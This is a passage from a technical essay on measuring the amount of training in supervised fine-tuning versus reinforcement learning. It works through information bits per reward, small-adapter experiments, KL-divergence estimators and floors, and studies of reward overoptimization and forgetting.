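In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same comparison to the largest models. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and he estimates that each token delivers about 3 bits for most of a model's initial training. RL on reasoning problems delivers less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, because the model writes that many tokens before it gets a reward. On long AI agent tasks, RL may deliver one bit per million tokens. Ord concludes that the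 shift to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Most of that factor comes from the length of the rollouts. With 300-token responses, as in the invented example, the factor would be about 300. Ord also describes his figures as upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the available information. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

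### The invented example in bits

Trait A's 2,000 demonstrations contain 600,000 tokens. Assuming one bit per token, they carry about 600,000 bits. The second pass through the same text adds no new information. Trait B's 32,000 rollouts carry at most 32,000 bits.

RL trained on eight times as many tokens as SFT but received at most about a nineteenth as many bits. The ranking by bits doesn't depend much on the assumption. RL would receive more bits than SFT only if the model gave the demonstrations' tokens an average probability above 96%, which is unlikely for text from an outside source.

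The true total for trait B is below 32,000 bits, because the rate was rarely near 50%. If the rate rose steadily from 1% to 90%, the average reward would carry 0.78 bits and the total would be about 25,000 bits. If it stayed near 1% for much of the run, the total would be far lower. The first batch of 400 rollouts carries about 32 bits.

### Testing the argument with small adapters

If RL delivers so few bits, the model shouldn't need many parameters to store them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The adapter's rank sets how thin $B$ and $A$ are, and therefore how many parameters are trained.

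In one RL run, the open model Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. Training only the smallest adapter, of rank 1, worked as well as training all the model's weights. That adapter has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. In SFT on larger datasets, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

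Both results fit the argument, but the RL result is a weak test of it. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so even the smallest adapter had about twenty times the capacity it needed. A stricter test would use an adapter with barely enough capacity.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built one. Even rank-1 LoRA needs thousands of parameters for each matrix, because $B$ and $A$ must match the matrix's dimensions. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes its directions from the existing weights instead:

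$$W' = W + U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top$$

It works as follows.

1. Decompose $W$ into its strongest directions, which gives the fixed matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. The main experiments keep only two directions.
2. Draw $u$ small random matrices $P_i$ and fix them too.
3. Train only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$, which set how much of each random matrix to mix in.
4. Share the same numbers between many of the model's weight matrices.

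The last step matters because a large model has hundreds of weight matrices, so even one number per matrix would mean hundreds of numbers. If all the matrices share the same numbers, the whole update can be as small as one number.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, and tried several learning rates at each adapter size.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL (GRPO) | Accuracy after SFT |
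|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed an update 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL, and worked best with at least a million parameters. On six harder mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters with RL raised the average score from 40.3 to 53.2, while training every weight raised it to 55.2.

The size of the gains on GSM8K is uncertain, although RL beats SFT on any of the readings below. The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in this comparison, but its table for the harder training set lists 88.2% for the same model (a figure from another group) and 76.0% for a smaller one. If 88.2% is the right baseline, RL with 13 parameters gained about 3 points instead of 15, and SFT made the model worse. The paper also describes the 120-parameter result as a score of 95% in one place and as 95% of the possible improvement in another.

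The result also shows that the count of reward bits is only a loose upper bound on what the model learns. The GSM8K run used 4 rollouts per problem over three passes, or 90,000 rollouts, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. The 13 parameters hold 16 bits each, so everything the model learned from RL fit into 208 bits, less than 1/400 of that maximum.

### Why did SFT do worse in a small adapter?

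Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the methods differ in how easily they separate signal from noise. In their account, the features of an RL response that matter for success correlate with high rewards, while the others don't. Over many fresh rollouts, the useful features accumulate and the rest cancel out. A demonstration has no reward to distinguish useful details from irrelevant ones, so SFT fits both equally, and a small adapter runs out of capacity.

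They also note that their SFT was off-policy, because the model trained on answers it hadn't written, and that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide some evidence that this matters. They trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and a teacher model supplies a target for every token, as SFT does. On mathematics, this earned about 10% more reward than RL with the same kind of adapter and the same number of training steps.

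A small adapter can therefore make good use of a dense signal, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain why SFT failed. The source of the text may matter more. (The teacher had already learned the task by RL, which also helps, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test SFT on outside demonstrations in the same adapter.)

Alternatively, the model may have had little to learn from RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that it could already do the mathematics and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. If so, SFT on short answers could fail with an adapter of any size because it trains the model in the wrong style. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen's initial training included similar problems. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the base model as well as the method.

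### More bits don't always teach more

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, describes a small experiment that isolates the effect of the reward. Small neural networks had to memorise one value out of $N$. Supervised training took two examples whatever the value of $N$. RL with a right-or-wrong reward took 19 attempts when $N$ was 10, 129 when it was 100 and 599 when it was 500.

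Identifying one value out of 500 takes about 9 bits. A guess with a 1-in-500 chance of being right provides about 0.02 bits, so RL would need about 430 attempts, reasonably close to the 599 observed. At one bit per attempt, it would need only 9. The entropy formula works well here, where the bits concern exactly what the network has to learn.

The post also tried a more informative reward, based on how close each guess came, but it did not help. The networks took about 7,000 attempts with 10 values and failed to finish within 10,000 attempts with 100 or more values, because they had learned to collect partial credit for near misses. A version of the experiment with language models mostly failed to train under either method, so this evidence comes from very simple networks.

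Chaudhry's counting task is a starker example in a language model. In one control run, the reward was a coin flip, so each of the 19,200 rewards carried one bit, the maximum, but no information about the task. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, while a run with the same prompts and settings but a real answer checker reached 78.7%. The formula measures how unpredictable a reward is, regardless of the cause. The coin-flip result comes from a single run, but repeating it would not make the rewards informative about counting.

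Similarly, GRPO beat RFT by 8 to 9 points on that task, even though the correct responses that RFT used as demonstrations carry many bits by surprisal. Those responses came from the base model, so their surprisal mostly reflects which of many familiar responses the model happened to sample. On a third set of prompts, where GRPO led RFT by 10.9 points, an RFT variant that sampled new responses in each of three rounds closed 3.2 points of that gap.

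### Which bits concern the trait?

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, argues that critics of RL count bits without considering whether they are relevant to the task. Next-token prediction provides many bits, but most concern tokens that hardly affect whether the task succeeds, while the few bits RL provides all concern success. The post assumes that the reward measures exactly what the trainer wants, which the coin flips clearly didn't. It also concedes that RL provides too few bits to teach something large, such as a language from scratch, and works only when the base model is already close to the goal.

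*What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the useful part of a demonstration from the rest. A surprising token may be what the demonstration is meant to teach, or just a phrasing the model wouldn't use. The method compares how well the base model predicts each token with and without the prompt, and gives more weight in training to tokens that the prompt helps to predict. In mathematics and programming, this worked better than standard SFT, which suggests that a demonstration's bits shouldn't all be counted equally.

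The measure still wouldn't isolate a trait. Suppose a user asks the model to delete a folder called "invoices" and the demonstrated reply is "Should I delete the invoices folder?" The word "invoices" would score highly because the prompt makes it much easier to predict, even though the trait is the decision to ask.

For a trait that a response either shows or doesn't, a simple calculation separates that decision from the wording. Let $T$ stand for the trait appearing. If the demonstration $y$ shows the trait, its surprisal splits exactly in two:

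$$-\log_2 \pi(y|x) = -\log_2 \pi(T|x) - \log_2 \pi(y|T,x)$$

The first term is the surprisal of showing the trait at all, and the second is the surprisal of showing it in these particular words. Trait A starts at 30%, so the first term is about 1.7 bits. In a 300-bit demonstration, the other 298 bits or so come from the wording.

The table compares the first term with the average information in a yes-or-no reward.

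| Current rate of the trait | Bits about the trait in one demonstration | Bits in one reward, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

When the trait is rare, a demonstration provides about 80 times as much information as a rollout. When the trait appears more than 50% of the time, a rollout provides more, because failures are then the surprising outcome and demonstrations don't include any.

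Counted this way, trait A's 2,000 demonstrations carry about 3,500 bits at the starting rate, and fewer as the rate rises. Trait B's rewards carry up to 32,000 bits. The ranking reverses again, and RL now delivers up to about nine times as many bits. The wording is sometimes relevant, since it can show the model how to ask a good question or when asking is unnecessary. But a researcher would have to decide how many of the 298 bits to include, and could choose any number from none to all.

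### Can bits serve as a dose?

The number of bits can be estimated for both methods, but it doesn't meet the other conditions for a unit of dose. It depends on the trait, because 16 rollouts carry at most 1.3 bits when the trait appears 1% of the time and at most 16 bits when it appears half the time. It also doesn't predict the response to training, as the coin flips show.

Counting bits also misses the value of repetition. A learner that had worked out the grader's rule could predict every reward from the text of the rollout, so further rewards would give it no new information, although the entropy formula would still count up to one bit for each. Those rewards still raise the rate of the behaviour, because a model can represent the rule long before it follows it reliably. The instruction behind trait B fits in one sentence, and most of the 32,000 rollouts train the model to act on it.

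Bits are still a useful upper limit on what RL can learn about its reward, especially when planning a run. A batch of 400 rollouts provides at most 32 bits when the trait's rate is 1%, but about 350 when it is 30%. The laboratory could therefore train trait B faster by first raising its rate with a few demonstrations. But trait B would then have received both supervised fine-tuning and RL, which would make its dose even harder to compare with trait A's.

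## What does KL divergence from the base model measure?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model measures how much training has changed the probabilities that a model gives to its possible responses. Researchers can estimate it for both SFT and RL because they need only the base model and the trained model, not a record of the training. But it measures the size of the change rather than the amount of training, and some traits need a much larger change than others, whichever method trains them.

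### Definition

For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the base model $\pi_0$ is

$$KL(\pi\,||\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible response $y$. Each response contributes the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write it than the base model, weighted by how often the trained model writes it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The total is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise.

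Suppose a model can respond in only two ways when a user tells it to delete a file: it can ask for confirmation or delete the file. The base model asks 30% of the time and the trained model 90%, like trait A in the invented example. The KL divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} = 0.989 - 0.195 = 0.794 \text{ nats}$$

A real model has far too many possible responses to list. But the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the KL divergence splits into a sum over token positions:

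$$KL(\pi\,||\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t KL\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,||\,\pi_0(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. At each position, the formula compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the text the trained model has written so far. Researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

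### Direction

Swapping the two models changes the result. The formula above gives trained-to-base KL, which is large when the trained model often writes things the base model rarely would. Base-to-trained KL, or $KL(\pi_0\,||\,\pi)$, is large when the trained model has nearly stopped writing things the base model often wrote. In the two-response example, trained-to-base KL is 0.79 nats and base-to-trained KL is 1.03 nats.

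The gap can be much wider. If training raised the rate of asking to 99.9% instead of 90%, trained-to-base KL would rise from 0.79 to 1.20 nats, but base-to-trained KL would rise from 1.03 to 4.22. If the trained model always asked, trained-to-base KL would still be 1.20, but base-to-trained KL would be infinite, because the base model sometimes does something the trained model never does.

RL trainers usually log trained-to-base KL because a KL penalty limits it and the rollouts already come from the trained model. Measuring base-to-trained KL normally requires a separate set of responses from the base model. The direction matters for research on forgetting, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that base-to-trained KL predicted forgetting slightly better than trained-to-base KL did.

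### Response length, prompts and temperature

Some researchers report KL per response and others divide it by the number of tokens. Suppose trait A's responses have 300 tokens and training changed only the first, which determines whether the model asks. The KL is 0.79 nats per response, or 0.0026 per token. If training also doubled the length of the responses without any other change, the KL per token would halve. A slight change of style that adds 0.01 nats at every token would add 3 nats per 300-token response, nearly four times as much as the trait.

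The choice of prompts can matter just as much. If the model has changed only on prompts that involve an irreversible action, and one test prompt in ten involves one, the average KL falls from 0.79 to 0.079 nats. Comparing two traits therefore requires prompts that are equally relevant to each. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the new task, partly because the model had too many earlier abilities to test them all.

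Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks each token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of one token against another. If a single token decides whether the model asks, a temperature of 0.5 would lower the base model's rate of asking from 30% to 16% and raise the trained model's from 90% to 99%. Trained-to-base KL would more than double, to 1.78 nats, even though neither model's weights had changed. With greedy decoding, the KL would be infinite, because the base model would never ask and the trained model always would.

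### Estimating KL from samples

Researchers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate KL divergence by sampling responses and averaging a score computed for each one. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post that has shaped common practice, compares three such scores, all computed from a probability ratio $r$. For trained-to-base KL, the samples come from the trained model, and $r$ is the base model's probability for the sampled response divided by the trained model's.

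The estimator $k_1 = -\ln r$ follows directly from the definition. It has the right average, but individual samples can be negative even though the true KL can't, so the estimate is noisy. $k_2 = \frac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2$ is never negative and is less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. Schulman's third estimator, $k_3 = (r-1) - \ln r$, adds a term to $k_1$ that tends to cancel its noise. The added term has an average of zero, so $k_3$ still has the right average, and it is never negative.

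Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. The bias of $k_2$ was 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, the bias of $k_2$ grew to 25%, while $k_1$ was only a little noisier than the others.

Training a trait can move a model much further than that. The table below applies the estimators to a model with only two possible responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, using the rates from the invented example. The standard deviation for a single sampled response is in brackets.

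| Estimator | Trait A, 30% to 90% | Trait B, 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True trained-to-base KL | 0.79 | 3.82 |
| $k_1$ | 0.79 (0.91) | 3.82 (2.04) |
| $k_2$ | 0.73 (0.39) | 9.37 (2.25) |
| $k_3$ | 0.79 (1.09) | 3.82 (0.93) |

With $k_2$, trait B appears to have moved the model 13 times as far as trait A, but the true ratio is just under 5. The least noisy estimator also differs between the traits, since $k_3$ is noisier than $k_1$ for trait A but less noisy for trait B.

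Amini and colleagues found a more serious problem with $k_3$ in a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, to write positive film reviews, then estimated the trained-to-base KL on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, about sixteen times as large. They attribute the lower average to numerical instability and the larger spread to rare negative reviews, for which $r$ is enormous because the original model often wrote them and the trained model almost never did.

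In the two-response example, suppose the trained model asks for confirmation 99.9% of the time. More than half of the average of $k_3$ comes from the one response in a thousand that doesn't ask. A sample of 100 responses would usually include no such response, so the estimate would be about 0.50 nats instead of 1.20. With $k_1$, the same sample would give almost exactly the right answer.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which uses the sum over tokens. It samples responses as before, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, instead of using only the sampled token. This technique is called Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate is correct on average, never negative and never noisier than $k_1$. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 0.11 with one response per prompt and 0.03 with ten. It adds little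 computation because the models already compute these probabilities, but the software must keep all of them, not just the sampled token's.

All of these methods need samples from the right distribution. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a function that computes $k_3$ for each token, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution whose probabilities it uses. Otherwise the result is still non-negative, but it doesn't estimate KL in either direction. This could happen if a trainer samples rollouts at temperature 0.7 and scores them at 1. It would also happen if a researcher scored the SFT demonstrations instead of sampling new responses from the trained model.

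### Two meanings of "forward KL"

The terms "forward" and "reverse" KL cause confusion because papers apply them to different pairs of models. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" for base-to-trained KL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the KL from an ideal policy $\pi^*$ to the trained model, $KL(\pi^*\,||\,\pi)$. If the demonstrations come from the ideal policy, the SFT loss equals this KL plus a constant, so SFT minimises it. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, $KL(\pi\,||\,\pi^*)$, where the ideal policy is the one that maximises reward minus the penalty.

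A reader who missed this could combine the two papers and wrongly conclude that SFT forgets little, reasoning that SFT minimises forward KL and that low forward KL means little forgetting. Both papers found that SFT forgets more than RL. The terms "trained-to-base" and "base-to-trained" avoid the problem by naming both models.

### KL as a common axis for two methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for an imperfect reward. It used KL to compare RL with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and a scorer picks the best one. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes which responses users see, so the distribution of those responses also has a KL divergence from the base model's.

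The scorer in their experiments was a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then used RL and best-of-n to try to raise the proxy score while tracking the gold score.

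They plotted the scores against $d = \sqrt{KL(\pi\,||\,\pi_0)}$. The square root makes sense because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the shift. In Schulman's test, moving a bell curve by 0.1 gave a KL of 0.005, and moving it ten times as far gave a KL of 0.5, a hundred times as much. The gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

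The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

RL, however, needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL. Without a penalty, KL in RL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of $n$. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, although it gives regular trends within one method. They reasoned that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without improving the score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

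The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Both methods optimize the proxy score, so this plot compares models after the same response to training. RL still eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. They ran nearly all of these experiments with one set of tasks and mostly default RL settings, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other setups.

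### What later work added

Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL of best-of-n. They calculated it with a formula that many papers had used:

$$KL_{\text{best-of-n}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-16, this gives 1.84 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when no two responses have the same score and every response is so unlikely that the $n$ samples rarely include the same one twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to some cases where different responses can have the same score. It also showed that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible responses, each has its own score,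 and the scores vary continuously.

Long responses scored by a reward model nearly meet these conditions, so the formula was probably accurate enough for Gao and colleagues. Any error would strengthen their finding, because the true KL of best-of-n would be lower than they calculated.

For a yes-or-no trait, the formula overstates the KL because most responses tie. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them better. As $n$ increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. For both traits in the invented example, the formula gives 1.84 nats at $n = 16$. Best-of-16 would raise trait A from 30% to 99.7% at a true KL of 1.18 nats, and trait B from 1% to 15% at a true KL of 0.27 nats.

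Mroueh also explains where the square root comes from. If high rewards are rare enough under the base model (technically, if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails with variance factor $\sigma^2$), the average reward can't rise by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 KL}$, whatever the training method. So the pattern researchers saw in experiments is partly a mathematical limit. For a reward of 0 or 1, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4, so a rise of 60 percentage points needs at least 0.72 nats of trained-to-base KL, and 89 points needs at least 1.58.

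The same kind of scaling law also holds for methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to how often GPT-4 preferred these models' responses over reference answers. The RL curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. This shows that the curve's form applies to more than one kind of training, but not that a nat of KL corresponds to the same change in each.

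### The KL floor

Mroueh's limit applies to any reward of a given spread, so it doesn't take the trait's starting rate into account. For a trait that a response either shows or doesn't, an exact minimum is available. Let $p$ be the rate under the base model and $q$ the rate under the trained model. For a single prompt, KL splits in the same way as the surprisal of a demonstration, into a part about the trait and a part about the wording:

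$$KL(\pi\,||\,\pi_0) = \underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{change in the rate}} + \underbrace{q\,K_T + (1-q)\,K_N}_{\text{change in the wording}}$$

$K_T$ is the KL between the two models when we look only at responses that show the trait, and $K_N$ is the same quantity for responses that don't. Neither can be negative, so the total KL is at least the term for the change in the rate. That term is the KL floor, the smallest KL any method can produce if it moves the rate from $p$ to $q$.

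The floor follows from the data-processing inequality, which Mroueh uses for best-of-n. If we process the outputs of two models in the same way, the KL between the results can't be larger than the KL between the original outputs. Here, a grader processes each response by labeling it "shows the trait" or "doesn't".

| Change in rate | Floor for trained-to-base KL | Floor for base-to-trained KL |
|---|---|---|
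| Trait A, 30% to 90% | 0.79 nats | 1.03 nats |
| Trait B, 1% to 90% | 3.82 nats | 2.22 nats |
| Trait B relative to trait A | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |

The minimum trained-to-base KL for each trait equals its KL in the two-response model, because that model has no wording to change. Trait B's minimum is nearly five times trait A's, whatever the training method. Even if both runs moved the model no further than necessary, a researcher who compared raw KL might conclude that RL is more disruptive, when the whole difference comes from the traits' starting rates. Using the square root of KL would only reduce the ratio to 2.2.

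For trait B, the floor is also far above the 1.58 nats given by the square-root limit. The limit is close to the floor for trait A (0.72 nats compared with 0.79), but it greatly underestimates the KL divergence needed to make a rare behaviour common.

Some methods can reach the floor, at least in theory. Best-of-n with a yes-or-no grader reaches it because it changes how often the trait appears but not how the model words it. Reaching 90% would take 6 or 7 samples per prompt for trait A and about 230 for trait B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest trained-to-base KL for a rate of 100% is $-\ln p$, which can be achieved by discarding every response that fails the check. That gives 1.20 nats for trait A and 4.61 for trait B.

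The ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty also lies on the floor. Beirami and colleagues write this solution as

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is now the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 0 or 1, the probability of every response that shows the trait goes up by the same factor before rescaling, so the relative probabilities of different wordings don't change. A penalty of 0.147 would bring trait B to 90%, but the same penalty would bring trait A to 99.7%. Matching the penalty therefore doesn't match either the final rate or the KL. Real training doesn't follow the ideal solution exactly, because all prompts share the same weights and a change made for one response affects others.

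When training happens in stages, the minimum KL divergences for each stage don't add up to the minimum for the whole process. Suppose the laboratory first uses a few demonstrations to raise trait B from 1% to 30%, then uses RL to raise it to 90%. The SFT model must be at least 0.78 nats from the base model, and the final model must be at least 0.79 nats from the SFT model. These minimums sum to 1.57 nats, but the final model must be at least 3.82 nats from the base model. A paper that measures KL only from the start of its RL stage can therefore report a small divergence even when the trait has changed a lot from the base model.

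### KL above the floor

A partial remedy is to subtract the floor from the measured KL. The remainder, KL above the floor, measures how far the model moved beyond what the change in the trait's rate required. This remedy is our proposal and is not taken from published work.

Subtracting the floors can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the laboratory measures a trained-to-base KL of 5.0 nats for trait A, trained with SFT, and 6.0 nats for trait B, trained with RL. By raw KL, RL moved the model 20% further. Subtracting the floors of 0.8 and 3.8 nats leaves 4.2 nats for trait A and 2.2 for trait B, so SFT caused nearly twice as much additional movement.

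For a single prompt, KL above the floor comes entirely from changes in wording, some of which may be useful, such as asking a clear question instead of a vague one. It also grows with response length, because a small shift in style adds up over many tokens. If one trait's responses are much longer than the other's, the difference in KL may come more from length than from the training method.

The result also depends on how the researcher calculates the floor. Suppose trait A's starting rate is 5% on half of the prompts and 55% on the other half, and training brings both halves to 90%. The average rate still goes from 30% to 90%, but the average of the per-prompt floors is 1.33 nats instead of 0.79. A researcher who used the average rates would count the 0.54-nat difference as a change in wording. Calculating a floor for each prompt avoids this but requires many responses per prompt.

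Rare traits make this harder because a small error in the starting rate changes the floor a lot. One success in 100 tests is compatible with a true rate of 0.5%, which gives trait B a floor of 4.44 nats, or with a rate of 3%, which gives 2.83. This uncertainty is almost as large as the 2.2 nats left over in the example. Random grading mistakes that don't depend on which model wrote the response also make the estimated floor too low, so the KL above it comes out too high.

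Even with perfect measurements, KL above the floor measures how far the model moved, not how much training it received. If a run changed the model's style without affecting the trait, the floor would be zero and all the KL would be above it. There is also no reason to expect an additional nat to mean the same thing for two different traits. The correction is unnecessary if SFT and RL train the same trait, from the same base model, to the same rate on each prompt, because the floor is then identical for both and raw KL shows which method moved the model further.

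## Does reinforcement learning move a model less for the same change in behaviour?

In the most direct test so far, RL changed a model's outputs less than SFT did when both reached the same accuracy. This seems to be mainly because RL trains on the model's own responses, so SFT may change the outputs just as little if its demonstrations resemble what the model would write anyway. RL also tends to change fewer of the model's weights, but that result depends heavily on the learning rate and on how the computer stores the weights.

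### The RL's Razor experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained the same base models on the same prompts with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective rewarded the model for staying near its starting point.

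The demonstrations for mathematics, science and the robot task came from other models. For mathematics, the researchers sampled up to 16 responses per problem from DeepSeek R1 and kept one correct response for each of the 96% of problems where it produced one. GPT-4o answered the science questions. For the robot, an older control model called RT-1 supplied ten successful attempts for each of 100 starting positions of the can.

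They trained dozens of models with each method, because the settings affect how much a model learns and how far it moves. On the language tasks, SFT learning rates ran from $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ and RL learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. This overlap is unusual. In the studies by Hou and by Limozin and their colleagues, the RL learning rate was 10 to 50 times lower than the SFT rate, which alone would make RL move a model less. RL also processed only 8 prompts at a time, with 64 rollouts each, while SFT batches held 16 to 128 demonstrations. RL therefore probably didn't stay closer to the original model just because it took fewer or smaller steps.

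On the science questions, RL reached the same accuracy as SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. The same happened in a small image-recognition task that Shenfeld and colleagues built to study the effect. The network is given an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity is a correct output, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. RL rewarded all five answers. In one version of SFT, the correct answer in the demonstrations was always 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones.

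Which correct answers a network is trained to give can affect how far it moves from the base network. Suppose the base network names each even digit 16% of the time when it sees a 4, so its answer has the right parity 80% of the time. Training it to name only even digits, all equally often, gives a trained-to-base KL of $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. Training it always to answer 0 gives $\ln(1/0.16)$, or 1.83 nats. Both trained networks are always right, but the second has moved about eight times as far because it has also copied the demonstrator's habit of answering 0, which has nothing to do with parity.

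RL also changed the language models' internal activations less than SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models with similar accuracy on the new task, then compared the pattern of their activations with the base model's. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the RL models scored 0.94 and the SFT models 0.56. The paragraphs were unrelated to the training, so SFT had changed how the models processed ordinary text.

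### On-policy data or negative examples?

To find out which of these keeps RL close to the base model, Shenfeld and colleagues ran their four training objectives (GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce, SFT and SimPO) on the science questions. SimPO trains on both right and wrong answers, so they sampled the wrong ones from an outside model.

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which are on-policy, reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence than SFT and SimPO, which used outside data. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO even though it ignores bad responses, and SimPO behaved much like SFT even though it lowers the probability of bad responses. At least on this task, then, the source of the responses explains the gap, and negative examples contribute little.

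However, "on-policy" means both that the model wrote the responses itself and that it wrote them after its latest update. The outside data had neither property. SFT on a fixed set of the base model's own correct answers would separate the two, and if authorship is what matters, it could have the same effect as RL with much less compute. The four-way comparison also covers only one task and one base model, and SimPO differs from GRPO in its loss as well as in the source of its responses.

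### Why training on successes keeps a model close

The theory starts with Shenfeld and colleagues' Lemma 5.1, the result behind the KL floor for a rate of 100%: filtering out a model's failures gives the closest distribution that always succeeds. The proof is short. Let $S$ be the set of successful responses, and let $q$ be any distribution that always succeeds. Every response that $q$ produces is in $S$, and for those responses the base model's probability is $\pi_0(S)$, its success rate, times $\pi_0(y|S)$, the response's share of the successes. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

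$$KL(q\,||\,\pi_0) = KL\big(q\,||\,\pi_0(\cdot|S)\big) - \ln \pi_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The first is zero if $q$ is the filtered distribution and positive otherwise.

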